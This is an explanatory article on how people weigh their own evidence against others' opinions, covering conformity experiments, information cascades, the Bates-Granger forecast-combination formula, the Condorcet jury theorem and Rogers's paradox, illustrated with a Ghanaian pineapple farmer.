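# Individual versus social learning: how much people rely on others' opinions, how much they should, and who thinks independently

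## What are individual learning, social learning and conformity?

Individual learning is finding things out by looking, trying and measuring for yourself, and social learning is finding things out from other people. Most of what anyone knows draws on both. Since the 1950s, psychologists, economists and anthropologists have run experiments on how people combine the two and whether they rely on others more or less than they should.

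Individual information is what a person learns from their own observation, trials or private evidence. Social information is what a person learns from others' statements, choices or results. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, a review of the experiments, distinguish the two by whether the information has passed through another person's mind, where error, bias or deceit can enter, or only through the learner's own senses. Social information need not be a message, since it can also come from watching someone who is unaware of being observed.

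In the 1990s, farmers in part of Ghana's Eastern Region began to replace maize and cassava with pineapple for export to Europe, which required chemicals they had not used before. A farmer who had just switched could try an amount of fertilizer and look at her harvest, which would give her individual information about how much to use. She could also ask a neighbour, notice how many sacks he bought, or see how his fruit turned out. All three are forms of social learning, which *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines as changing one's beliefs after observing others' actions, observing the consequences of those actions, or talking to people. The sacks would show her only how much fertilizer the neighbour thought was right, while his harvest would give her some evidence of whether he was correct.

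A neighbour's trial can be as informative as one's own. In *Social Learning Through Networks* (2001), the economists Timothy Conley and Christopher Udry set out a simple model of the fertilizer problem. The best dose varies randomly around an unknown average, which each farmer wants to learn. If our farmer can see exactly which dose would have been best on her neighbour's plot, she should give his trial the same weight as her own. If she sees that dose with some error, his trial deserves less weight. When the variance of the error equals the variance of the best dose, her own trial should count twice as much as his.

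Real farmers know very little about their neighbours' plots. Conley and Udry surveyed about 450 people over 21 months and matched each at random with ten others in the same village. Only 11 percent of the pairs included someone who had ever received farming advice from the other. Respondents could say something about the inputs or harvest on roughly 7 percent of their matches' pineapple plots, and they could give a number in fewer than a third of those cases. More often they knew only whether the other farmer had harvested more or less than the village average. Even such limited information may be enough to act on. *Learning About a New Technology* (Conley and Udry, 2008), a later paper on the same region, presents evidence that farmers adopted the practices of neighbours who had done surprisingly well.

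The two kinds of information also mix as they pass from person to person. If our farmer talks to Kofi, and Kofi talks to Ama, our farmer can learn about Ama's harvest from a change in Kofi's dose without ever speaking to her. One neighbour's opinion may therefore rest on several people's trials, or on none of his own.

### Three things called conformity

Now suppose that most of the village uses a heavy dose. Our farmer might "conform" in three different ways, and writers on the subject have often used the word for all of them.

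She might say at a village meeting that a heavy dose is best, then go home and use a light one. This is public agreement with a group, which doesn't require a change of mind. The psychologist Solomon Asch recorded public answers in the line-judging experiments reported in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956). A student heard a whole group give a plainly wrong answer and then had to answer in front of them.

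Or she might take the majority's answer, a heavy dose, as her best guess at the truth, because so many farmers are unlikely to all be wrong. According to *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?* (2019), this works well when each person is more likely than chance to choose correctly and decides independently of the others. *Conformity and its look-a-likes* (van Leeuwen, Kendal and colleagues, 2015) explains that the majority's choice is informative because many people, each with their own ways of learning, have converged on it. She should therefore count people rather than repetitions. If one neighbour recommends the heavy dose six times and four others each recommend the light dose once, the majority favours the light dose.

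The third sense is conformist transmission, which means copying the majority at a rate higher than its share of the group. If 60 percent of farmers use the heavy dose, a newcomer who copies one farmer at random has a 60 percent chance of using it too. Theorists call this random copying unbiased. A conformist newcomer has a higher chance. *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission* (Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich, 2016) gives 90 percent as an illustration.

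The difference sounds like a technicality, but over time it decides what happens to the village. Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, write the chance of adopting an option as

P = x^f / (x^f + (1 − x)^f)

where x is the share of people who already have the option and f is the strength of conformity. With f = 1 copying is unbiased, and a 60 percent majority stays at 60 percent. With f = 2 the chance of adoption is 69 percent. If everyone chooses again by the same rule, the majority grows to 84 percent in the next round and 96 percent in the one after, and the light dose soon disappears. Two villages that start on opposite sides of one half will end up uniform and different from each other, and a few newcomers with other habits will not change that. This is why students of cultural evolution care about the "more than its share" clause. Unbiased copying has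 no such effect.

It also means that a good deal of evidence for social influence is not evidence for conformist transmission. Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, invited visitors at Edinburgh Zoo to answer questions on cards, in words or in drawings, and varied the share of written cards on a display board from none to all. Visitors were more likely to write when more of the displayed cards were written. But the relation was roughly linear, with no sign of the exaggerated response that conformist transmission requires (they call it hyper-conformity). Asch's data do not show this response either. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2008), in *Conformists and mavericks*, point out that his subjects gave the group's wrong answer less often than the share of the group that gave it. They do not conclude that the students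 were anti-conformists, because what the students saw for themselves favoured a different answer.

Similar behaviour does not prove that people copied each other. Farmers with the same soil and rain can each arrive at the same fertiliser dose independently. Dubois (2026), in *The illusion of conformity*, simulated groups of animals in which each individual adjusted its behaviour by trial and error and kept whatever worked best for it. No individual imitated or learned from another, yet on average about 95 percent of the groups settled on a single common behaviour. Predators were more likely to target an animal that stood out from its group, so what worked best for each animal still depended on what the others did.

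### Others as evidence and others as judges

The standard explanation of why people move towards a group's view comes from *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955), which distinguishes two kinds of influence. Informational influence is influence to accept what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence is influence to meet others' expectations, because they may approve or disapprove. Our farmer responds to informational influence when she thinks "they have probably noticed something", and to normative influence when she dreads remarks about her thin-looking field. The two usually occur together. Deutsch and Gerard's clearest example of informational influence alone is a measuring instrument. Someone who misjudges the length of a line may well change their answer after seeing a reliable instrument's reading,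 even though the instrument can't approve or disapprove of them.

To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard varied Asch's procedure with 101 students at New York University. Each student judged 36 sets of lines, and on 24 of them three supposed fellow participants agreed on a wrong answer. Students who sat face to face with the others and spoke their answers aloud went along with the error 7.1 times on average. Students who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons did so 5.9 times, still far more than people judging alone, who made under one error each in Asch's control group. Deutsch and Gerard took the errors that remained behind partitions as a sign that people were using the others' answers as information. But many of these students had not understood that the others could not identify them, so some of their errors may still have come from fear of disapproval.

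Normative influence, by contrast, was easy to increase. Deutsch and Gerard told some of the partitioned students that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, and errors doubled to an average of 12.5. The prize was for judging the lines correctly, so wanting to be accurate gave students no reason to yield more. Seven of the fifteen students in this condition mentioned feeling obliged to the others. Most conditions had only eleven to fifteen students, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

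The distinction between yielding to evidence and yielding to disapproval matters when judging whether people follow others "too much". Someone who yields to disapproval may still know the right answer, so only yielding to evidence bears directly on how well people learn.

### Independence, and being right

"Independence" can also refer to a behaviour, sticking to one's own answer when others disagree, or to a trait, which would be a lasting tendency to do so across different tasks and groups. Asch thought that psychologists had neglected independence, and wrote that resistance to the group belonged to the "facts about people" as much as conformity did. But he observed behaviour on only one task, and behaviour changes with the situation.

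Writing their own answers on paper before seeing the others' made most of Deutsch and Gerard's students look like independent thinkers. Students behind partitions who wrote nothing down first made an average of 5.9 errors by yielding to the group. Similar students doing the same task made 3.9 when they first wrote their answer on an erasable pad that they knew nobody else would ever read, and 1.4 when they wrote it on an ordinary sheet of paper. Evidence that independence is a personal trait is harder to find. Muthukrishna and colleagues gave 74 people in Vancouver a battery of tests and a line-judging task in which they saw other participants' real answers. People differed in how much they copied, but their scores on a standard personality inventory did not predict who would copy. The study could have missed a modest link with so few people, and it used only one kind of task.

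Independence, whether as a behaviour or a trait, is different from being right. In Asch's experiments the two coincided because he deliberately made the majority wrong, so anyone who held out against it was also correct. In a village, the majority may be right. A farmer who keeps to her own dose because of one unusually wet season is independent and quite possibly mistaken. Her cousin, who copies the practice of ten well-run plots, shows no independence but will probably do better.

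### Three research traditions and a puzzle

Three groups of researchers have worked on these matters, for a long time without much contact, and each began from its own question.

Social psychologists first studied social pressure. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Scientific American, 1955), Asch asked how, and how much, social forces constrain what people think. Later psychologists studied advice given without that pressure. In a typical experiment, a participant estimates the height of Mount Everest, sees a stranger's estimate and may then revise their own. Researchers are interested in how much the participant's estimate changes.

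In the early 1990s, economists began to ask whether people who decide one after another, each seeing what earlier people chose, will end up making the right choice. Their models assume that people reason well and want only to be correct, and that each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence of known reliability that nobody else sees. Even under these assumptions, people can end up making the wrong choice. A farmer whose own small trial of pineapple failed may sensibly plant it anyway because two others have, and the next farmer then can't learn of the failed trial from seeing her plant. Economists call a run of such decisions an information cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that behaviour can converge in this way even when nobody punishes those who deviate, so uniformity alone does not prove normative influence.

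Cultural evolution, the study of how skills, habits and beliefs spread and change as people learn from one another, began with the question of when copying others is beneficial. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman set out the field's mathematics in a 1981 book, followed by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in 1985. Boyd and Richerson's models and later ones imply that people should copy more when learning on their own is difficult or takes a lot of time, effort or risk, when the majority is large, and when the environment is stable enough for old solutions to still work. In most experiments in this tradition, people choose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards and see some information about what others chose.

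This last tradition also gives a reason to expect people to copy a lot. Humans are "a cultural species", as Muthukrishna and colleagues put it, and depend on knowledge that no individual could work out alone. Our farmer did not invent the pineapple, the fertilizer or the export trade. We would therefore expect people to be good at using what others know and, if anything, to rely on it too much. Many readers have thought that Asch's experiments confirm this.

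When participants in experiments want to be accurate and have both their own information and information from others, they usually give too little weight to what comes from others. Morin and colleagues count 45 studies with this result and four with the opposite one. The result appeared in all three research traditions, but theorists in those traditions had not predicted it. "Too little" means less than the weight that would make people's answers as accurate as possible, so the finding depends on being able to determine that weight.

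## How much weight should other people's opinions get?

Other people's opinions deserve more weight the more accurate those people are, and less the more their mistakes resemble one's own. For questions about a quantity, a formula from economic forecasting gives the exact weight, but yes-or-no questions need a different calculation.

### Estimating a quantity

Suppose our farmer and her neighbour Kofi each guess the weight of a truckload of pineapples. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, but both make random errors. Let s1 be the standard deviation (SD) of her errors, which is roughly the size of a typical error, and let s2 be the SD of his. Let r be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if knowing her error would not help predict his, and 1 if the two always rise and fall together.

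If she gives Kofi's guess a weight of w, her final estimate is 1 − w times her own guess plus w times his. The variance of its error, which is the square of the SD, is

(1 − w)²·s1² + w²·s2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s1·s2

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

w = (s1² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger proposed this weight in 1969 for combining pairs of economic forecasts, as Clements (2017) recounts in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*. The weight minimises the average squared error, which counts overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. If overloading the truck is worse for our farmer than underloading it, she should add a safety margin to her final figure, but the weights stay the same if the errors are bell-shaped.

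When the errors are independent (r = 0), the formula simplifies to s1² / (s1² + s2²). Conley and Udry's rule that a farmer's own fertilizer trial can deserve twice the weight of her neighbour's is the case where s2² is twice s1².

Now let both have an SD of 10 kg and independent errors. The best weight is 0.5, a simple average, and it cuts the SD of her error from 10 kg to 7.07 kg. Smaller weights achieve less, but the curve is flat near the bottom:

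| Weight on Kofi's guess | SD of her final error | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 kg | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9.06 kg | 32% |
| 0.2 | 8.25 kg | 60% |
| 0.3 | 7.62 kg | 81% |
| 0.4 | 7.21 kg | 95% |
| 0.5 | 7.07 kg | 100% |

Someone who gives a stranger's estimate a weight of 0.3 is clearly below the benchmark but still gets about four fifths of the benefit, while someone who ignores the estimate gets none. An average weight of 0.3 could come from everybody moving 30 percent of the way toward the other estimate, or from a mixture of people who average the two estimates and people who don't move at all. The average alone therefore doesn't show how much people lose by under-using others' opinions.

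Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a load weighs 500 kg and two people guess 490 and 520. Their errors are 10 and 20, or 15 on average, but the average of their guesses is off by only 5. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* calls it "bracketing" when the truth lies between the two estimates like this. If they had guessed 510 and 520 instead, the average of their guesses would be off by 15, the same as their average error. Averaging therefore can't do worse than the two people do on average, although it can do worse than the better one. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* reports that many participants wrongly thought averaging two estimates would be no more accurate than the average judge.

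### When averaging hurts

If Kofi is much worse at guessing than our farmer, a simple average of their guesses makes her less accurate. If their errors are independent, the variance of the average is (s1² + s2²)/4, where s1 is her SD and s2 is Kofi's. This is larger than her own variance when Kofi's SD is more than about 1.73 times hers, as Bednarik and Schultze (2015) show in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*. For example, if her SD is 10 kg and Kofi's is 20 kg, the average has an SD of 11.2 kg.

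She still shouldn't ignore him. The best weight on his guess is 0.2, which lowers her SD to 8.9 kg. As long as the errors are independent, the best weight on another person's guess is never zero, however inaccurate they are.

Bates and Granger's own example combined two simple trend-line forecasts of an index of gas, electricity and water output. In the recalculated figures Clements gives for 1950 to 1965, the better forecast had a total squared error of 84.4 and the worse one 263.3, slightly more than three times as much. Averaging the two equally would have given a total of about 110, which is worse than using the better forecast alone. Giving the worse forecast a weight of 0.16 reduced the total to 78.8, but this gain was small and required choosing the weight in hindsight. It also came largely from one trend line running too high while the other ran too low. After Clements and his co-author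 corrected each forecast for its past bias, the best weight on the worse one was negative.

### Shared errors

People who learned from the same source or looked at the same thing tend to make the same mistakes. If two people are equally accurate, the best weight is one half whatever the correlation r between their errors, as *Combination of Forecasts* points out, but averaging helps less as r rises. The variance of the average is s²(1 + r)/2, where s is the SD of each estimate. If s is 10 kg, averaging reduces our farmer's SD to 7.07 kg when r = 0, 8.66 kg when r = 0.5 and 9.49 kg when r = 0.8, and doesn't reduce it at all when r = 1.

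*The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds* explains the value of independence through bracketing, which occurs when two people's estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. With unbiased errors, this happens half the time if the errors are independent, but only a third of the time if they are bell-shaped with a correlation of 0.5.

Correlated errors also limit how accurate a large crowd can be. If each person's error has an SD of 10 kg and the errors correlate at 0.5, the average of a thousand estimates still has an SD of about 7.07 kg, no better than the average of two estimates with independent errors. Independence is rare in forecasting. *Combining Forecasts* (2020) describes forecasts as "almost always positively correlated and often highly so".

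When two people also differ in accuracy, the best weight depends on how correlated their errors are. If Kofi's SD is 15 kg and our farmer's is 10 kg, the best weight for his guess is 0.31 when their errors are independent, 0.14 when r = 0.5, and zero when r is two thirds. Above that, the best weight is negative. Suppose the way the load is stacked misleads them both, but misleads Kofi more. If his guess is higher than hers, hers is probably already too high, and she should move away from his. In general, the less accurate guess gets a negative weight when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller SD to the larger. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues give this condition in *The forecast combination puzzle*.

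However, nobody should move away from a neighbour's guess without good evidence about r. According to *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), restricting estimated weights to between 0 and 1 introduces a small bias but makes the result much less variable.

### Weights that people have to guess

Our farmer does not know s1, s2 or r. She has to estimate them from experience, and her errors reduce the benefit of weighting. Claeskens and colleagues used this to explain why simple averages often beat supposedly optimal weights, a long-standing puzzle in forecasting. A weight estimated from past performance is partly random, and that randomness adds to the error of the final forecast.

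Errors in estimating the best weight can make weighting less accurate than simple averaging. If Kofi's SD is 12 kg and hers is 10, with independent errors, the best weight on his guess is 0.41, which gives an SD of 7.68 kg, compared with 7.81 for averaging. If she estimates the best weight with a typical error of only 0.1, unrelated to the guesses themselves, her SD is 7.84, slightly worse than averaging. Correlations are especially difficult to estimate. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, describes large comparisons in which methods that ignored correlations did better than methods that tried to account for them.

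Bednarik and Schultze looked at what happens when people overrate their own ability. A farmer might think Kofi's error variance, relative to hers, is three times what it really is. If they are equally good, she gives his estimate a weight of 0.25, and the combined estimate has an SD of 7.9 kg, compared with 7.07 kg if she had averaged. If Kofi's SD is a third of hers, she gives him a weight of 0.75 when 0.9 would be best, but the combined estimate has an SD of 3.5 kg, compared with 5.3 kg for averaging. Even a biased sense of who is better is useful when the difference is large, but averaging is safer when it is small.

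### Yes-or-no questions

Yes-or-no answers have no midpoint, so people have to combine them by counting votes. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the main result about majority votes in 1785. If each member of a group has the same chance of being right, that chance is above 50%, and whether one member is right doesn't depend on whether the others are, then the majority is more likely to be right than any one member. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty.

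If three people each independently have a 67 percent chance of being right, the majority is right 74.5 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.67³, or 30.1 percent, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.67² × 0.33, or 44.4 percent. With eleven such people, the majority is right 88 percent of the time. If each person were right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three would be right just 35 percent of the time, because adding voters amplifies error when each is wrong more often than right.

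Consulting one equally reliable person doesn't improve your answer to a yes-or-no question, though it does help with estimates. If our farmer and Kofi are each right 67 percent of the time and disagree about whether the rains will come early, the evidence is balanced and she may as well keep her own answer. If Ama is equally reliable and sides with Kofi, the odds are about two to one against her answer and she should switch. She would need to be right more than about 80 percent of the time to justify disagreeing with them both.

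The independence assumption is hard to meet because people who never talk to one another may still have read the same report or trusted the same witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls these influences common causes and explains that they usually make people right or wrong together. Separating the voters or keeping the ballot secret does not remove these influences.

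Suppose the evidence is good in 80 percent of cases, and each person is then right 75 percent of the time. In the other 20 percent it is misleading, and each person is right only 35 percent of the time. Each person is still right 67 percent of the time overall. A majority of three is now right 73.1 percent of the time, only a little worse than before. But a very large group is almost always right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so its accuracy levels off at 80 percent instead of approaching certainty.

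Philosophers have tried to save the theorem by requiring independence only among people facing the same evidence. But the theorem then requires each person to be more likely right than wrong even when that evidence is misleading, which is implausible. The *Jury Theorems* entry concludes that larger groups can still be more reliable under realistic assumptions, but not infallible. So our farmer should usually take a majority seriously, but give additional votes less weight if the voters all listened to the same agricultural officer.

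### Should a stranger count as much as oneself?

In most experiments, participants know only that the other person is also a participant. Morin and colleagues argue that this is enough to set a benchmark. The opinions of two randomly chosen participants should get equal weight, and an opinion should not lose weight merely because it is someone else's, unless there is reason to suspect deceit or a garbled message. The average participant should therefore give as much weight to a random fellow participant's opinion as to her own.

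Some participants are better than others and should give advice less than half the weight. But in any pair, the two best weights from Bates and Granger's formula add up to exactly 1, whatever the difference in accuracy or the correlation. If our farmer should give Kofi 0.3, Kofi should give her 0.7. The best weights therefore average 0.5 across partners, and an experimenter can find evidence of under-use without measuring anyone's ability. If partners give each other an average weight of 0.3, at least some of them must be giving too little.

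Suppose people know their own accuracy but not their partner's. Half have errors with an SD of 10, half have errors with an SD of 20, and the errors are independent. With a randomly chosen partner, the more accurate people should give their partner's opinion a weight of 0.29 and the less accurate people 0.62, which averages 0.45. An average weight slightly below one half therefore doesn't by itself show that people are weighting opinions wrongly.

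*Reasoning About Social Sources to Learn From Actions and Outcomes* (Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman, 2017) takes a more permissive view of what is rational. It models a learner who forms beliefs about how knowledgeable, confident and reliable another person is, and then weighs that person's choices against direct evidence. The learner need not start by assuming that a stranger is as competent as she is. If she believes she is better informed, it is rational, given that belief, to discount what others say. In four experiments that varied the other person's knowledge, confidence and reliability, participants' beliefs fitted the model.

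Disagreement can strengthen such a belief. Suppose a woman believes she is right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and thinks a stranger is equally likely to be as good as she is or to be guessing at random. If the stranger disagrees with her, her estimate of the probability that he is as good should fall from 50 percent to 26 percent, because two good judges seldom disagree. Her reasoning is valid, but she will be badly wrong about him if she is not as good as she thinks.

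Morin and colleagues reply that this does not explain why she would think herself better informed than a random person on a subject that neither knows much about. The reply seems right about accuracy. Someone can give others' opinions the weight that follows from her beliefs and still answer less accurately than she could have, and if most participants believe they are better than most participants, many of them are mistaken. The objection does show that people can under-use others' opinions without reasoning badly about them, because they may start from mistaken beliefs about themselves.

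Other evidence suggests that people also discount advice for reasons besides believing they are better judges. In the experiment reported in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants tended to average two other people's estimates, but often ignored advice when revising their own. Both groups had received the same feedback about past accuracy, and participants' beliefs about their own ability did not adequately account for the difference.

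Having an opinion of one's own can make people less accurate when they use the opinions of others. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel asked people to estimate the calories in foods using other people's estimates. Some could form their own opinion first and others could not. Those who could not were more accurate, despite having less information, because they weighted the opinions evenly while the rest stuck to their own.

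### Ideal and empirical benchmarks

Equal weighting relies only on the symmetry between two participants. That is not enough in economists' experiments with private signals, where people guess in sequence and each guess may already reflect earlier ones. How much weight to give a guess then depends on how the earlier participant made it, and there are two ways to determine that.

An ideal benchmark assumes that everyone reasons perfectly and knows that the others do too. An empirical benchmark is based on how often the earlier participants were right. Morin and colleagues question the ideal benchmark because it is right only for someone whose predecessors behave as the theory requires, and real participants do not.

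The same choice can be a mistake by the ideal benchmark and correct by the empirical one. Suppose each signal is right 67 percent of the time, two predecessors have guessed A, and the third participant's signal points to B. The ideal benchmark assumes both predecessors followed their signals, so she should guess A, and she under-uses social information if she guesses B. But if people are careless enough that each of those guesses is right only 58 percent of the time, the two together are weaker evidence than her one signal, and B is her best choice by the empirical benchmark.

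Other people's choices are also better evidence than the ideal benchmark implies when those people under-use social information. Suppose four participants have guessed A and the fifth participant's own signal points to B. If the first four were perfect reasoners, the third and fourth would have followed the first two whatever their own signals, so the four guesses would reflect only two signals and A would have a 67 percent chance of being right. If all four instead followed their own signals, the guesses reflect four signals and A has an 89 percent chance. The fifth participant should choose A in both cases, but sticking to B lowers her chance of being right by much more in the second.

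Morin and colleagues find the most concrete evidence that people underuse others' opinions in experiments that measure lost earnings. Participants in these experiments lost a substantial part of their potential winnings by relying on their own signals, and almost nothing by following others. But these losses are calculated with hindsight. A participant who gets no feedback during the experiment can't know whether her predecessors are right 58 or 67 percent of the time, so her lost earnings show that she could have been more accurate but don't show that she was unreasonable.

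Both benchmarks are harder to apply when people choose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. The best amount of copying then depends on whether participants see others' rewards or only their choices, how many people they can observe, and whether they must give something up to look. Morin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot always work out the best strategy, even within a single experiment of this kind.

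## When does learning for yourself beat copying?

How much weight you should give someone's opinion depends on how accurate they are, which depends on how they learned. A neighbour who tested a fertilizer dose last year probably knows something useful about this year, but one who copied someone who had copied someone else may be passing on a dose that stopped working long ago. So copying works well when few people do it, but it works badly when everyone does, because nobody is testing what still works.

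### Rogers's model

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988) turned this idea into a small mathematical model. He wanted to test the common assumption that culture must have made humans better off if natural selection gave them the capacity for it. He imagined a species called the snerdwump, whose members learn in one of two ways.

In each generation one behaviour is right, and it is worth b. Individual learners always find it but lose c in the process, so they end up with b − c. Social learners avoid this loss by copying a random member of the previous generation. The environment changes with probability u per generation, and a change makes anything learned earlier worthless.

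Let p be the share of copiers and q the chance that a copier is right. With probability 1 − p, she copies an individual learner, who was certainly right at the time. With probability p, she copies another copier, who was right with probability q. Either way, the behaviour is still right only if the environment has not changed since. Therefore

q = (1 − u)·[(1 − p) + p·q]

and solving for q gives

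q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − u))

The formula is the same in Rogers's own version, which has two possible environments. The wrong behaviour loses as much as the right one gains, so out-of-date information is worth zero on average, and q is the chance that a copier's information is still current.

Now let b = 1, c = 0.3 and u = 0.1:

| Share of copiers | Copier's payoff | Individual learner's payoff | Average payoff |
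|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 47% | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The first copier does very well because everyone she might copy has just checked the environment for themselves, so copying spreads. As it does, the chain between a copier and the last person who checked gets longer. When half the population copies, a copier's information is two generations old on average. When 74 percent copy, it is almost four generations old, and copiers and individual learners do equally well. If the share of copiers rises further, individual learners do better and the share falls back.

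Copying spread because it benefited each copier, but at this stable point the average payoff is 0.70, the same as if nobody copied. This result later became known as Rogers's paradox, because humans appear to have gained a great deal from learning from one another. Rogers concluded only that if human culture is beneficial, the reason must be something his model leaves out.

### What the model leaves out

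Rogers acknowledged that his model leaves out four things. Its snerdwumps don't prefer to copy successful individuals, don't prefer to copy better behaviours, can't improve on what they copy, and don't decide whether to copy or learn for themselves based on how good their information is. Later theorists found that changing these assumptions can make copying good for everyone.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson started with the last one. People can learn for themselves when it is easy and copy when it is hard. Suppose that in each generation, running a trial is easy for a random half of the farmers and lowers their payoff by 0.1, while it is hard for the other half and lowers theirs by 0.5. If they all ran their own trials, the average payoff would be 0.70, as before. If only the farmers with easy trials run them, they earn 0.90 and the copiers earn 0.82, for an average of 0.86. Nobody would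 gain by switching, because a farmer with an easy trial would get only 0.82 by copying, and a farmer with a hard one would get 0.50 by experimenting.

*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) gives the example of a hunter who happens to notice how the colour and texture of sea ice relate to its stability on a windy day. Most hunters never get such clear evidence, and they do better to copy. In Boyd and Richerson's models, people inherit a threshold for how good their own evidence must be before they rely on it. When good evidence is rare, natural selection can raise the threshold until most people copy most of the time, even when their own weak evidence points the other way. The population is then better off than it would be without copying.

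A second solution is the critical learner, who copies first and explores only if the result disappoints her. In a population of only critical learners, everyone ends the generation with the right behaviour. A newcomer who copies one of them is right unless the environment has just changed, so she has to explore only one time in ten. Her average payoff is 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97, compared with 0.70 for an individual learner. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda showed in *Critical social learning* (2007) that this strategy always does better than pure copying and usually better than pure individual learning. It can fail if copying is very inaccurate, if the environment changes very often, or if copying lowers the payoff much more than exploring does.

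Critical learners also become more useful to one another as their numbers grow, while Rogers's copiers become less so. *Does Culture Evolve?*, course notes from Stanford, works through a case in which individual learning lowers the payoff by 0.2 and succeeds only half the time, for an average payoff of 0.3. A critical learner in this case gets about 0.60 when she is the only one and 0.85 when everyone is like her. Each critical learner drops the failures she copied and often replaces them with something that works, so the next generation has better behaviour to copy. *Rogers paradox a solution* ran simulations with 1,000 individuals and three ways of learning, and critical learners took over almost the whole population.

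All this assumes that people can tell when a copied behaviour has failed. A farmer sees her harvest, but she may not know whether to blame the dose or the rain. Someone who copies an opinion about a distant war or a long-term forecast may never see any result. The critical learner is therefore a good model for skills but a much weaker one for beliefs that nobody can check soon.

People can also improve what they copy. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer tried to steady his kayak for shooting by fixing a wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of a European ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters still made crude copies, which they hid below the waterline out of embarrassment, and these worked. Boyd and colleagues use this story to show how copying gives each experimenter a better starting point. To show what can happen without such copying, they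 describe Sir John Franklin's well-equipped expedition, which became trapped in the ice at King William Island in the 1840s. Every man died, in a place where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for centuries.

A computer tournament that Luke Rendell and colleagues reported in *Why Copy Others?* (2010) made the evidence for copying look even stronger. Entrants submitted strategies for a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours, whose payoffs changed over time. In each round, a strategy could innovate (learn the payoff of a new behaviour), observe (see what others were doing and roughly what payoff they got), or exploit (use a behaviour it already knew). Only exploiting earned a payoff. The winner, out of 104 entries, learned almost entirely by observing and gave less weight to older information.

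Copying did so well in the tournament because individuals usually performed the best behaviour they knew. An observer therefore saw a sample of good behaviours, while an innovator drew one at random. Copiers in Rogers's model don't have this advantage, because his individual learners always find the right answer. How far the tournament's result applies elsewhere depends on whether people show others their best option. Farmers probably use the best method they know on their main field, but the opinions people offer casually at a village meeting may not be their best.

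### Conditions that favour finding out for yourself

Even with these additions, some situations still favour individual learning. In Rogers's model with b = 1, copying can get started only if u is smaller than c. In other words, the risk that last generation's answer has expired must be smaller than the cost of a fresh one. The stable share of copiers is then

p = 1 − u(1 − c) / ((1 − u)c)

If the chance that the environment changes rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the share of copiers falls from 74 to 42 percent, and at 0.3 it is zero. Rogers suggested that people should work out for themselves which foods to look for, because availability can change faster than tradition does. Hunting techniques are hard to discover and go out of date slowly, so they are worth copying.

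Copying the majority is especially risky just after a change. McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo (2012) point out in *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning* that everything people learned earlier is then wrong, so the majority is wrong too. Individual learners begin to find the new answer, but majority-copying holds back its spread until more than half the population has it. If the right behaviour differs from place to place but never changes over time, majority-copying does much better and can sometimes replace individual learning completely.

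McElreath and colleagues also found that when the environment changes over time, individuals who sometimes explore and sometimes copy replace those who only do one or the other. They explain that mixing protects a family line against disaster in the generation after a change. This matters because a line that doubles in one generation and halves in the next ends up no larger than it started, even though its average growth is 25 percent per generation. Someone who only wants to be right on average gains nothing from mixing at random and should choose whichever source is better at the time.

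Easy exploration reduces copying, much as rapid change does, because the only advantage of copying in Rogers's model is that it avoids the penalty for a trial. If that penalty drops from 0.3 to 0.15, the stable share of copiers falls from 74 to 37 percent. Our farmer can taste two varieties of pineapple in a minute, so she needn't ask anyone which she prefers, but a fertilizer trial takes her a season, so she should ask around first. The biologists Giraldeau, Valone and Templeton (2002) argue that copying may also bring no benefit when an animal can't watch others and explore at the same time, because watching takes time away from trials.

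Other people's best choice may also differ from one's own. Suppose that our farmer and Kofi each estimate the best dose for their own land with a typical error of 10 kg, but their soils differ, so that the best dose on his land is typically 10 kg away from the best dose on hers, in a direction she doesn't know. His estimate now has two sources of error for her, and the weight she should give it falls from one half to one third. His estimate is most useful to her at the beginning, because her own error shrinks as she runs more trials, while the difference in soils remains. After ten independent trials, she should give his estimate a weight of only about 5 percent.

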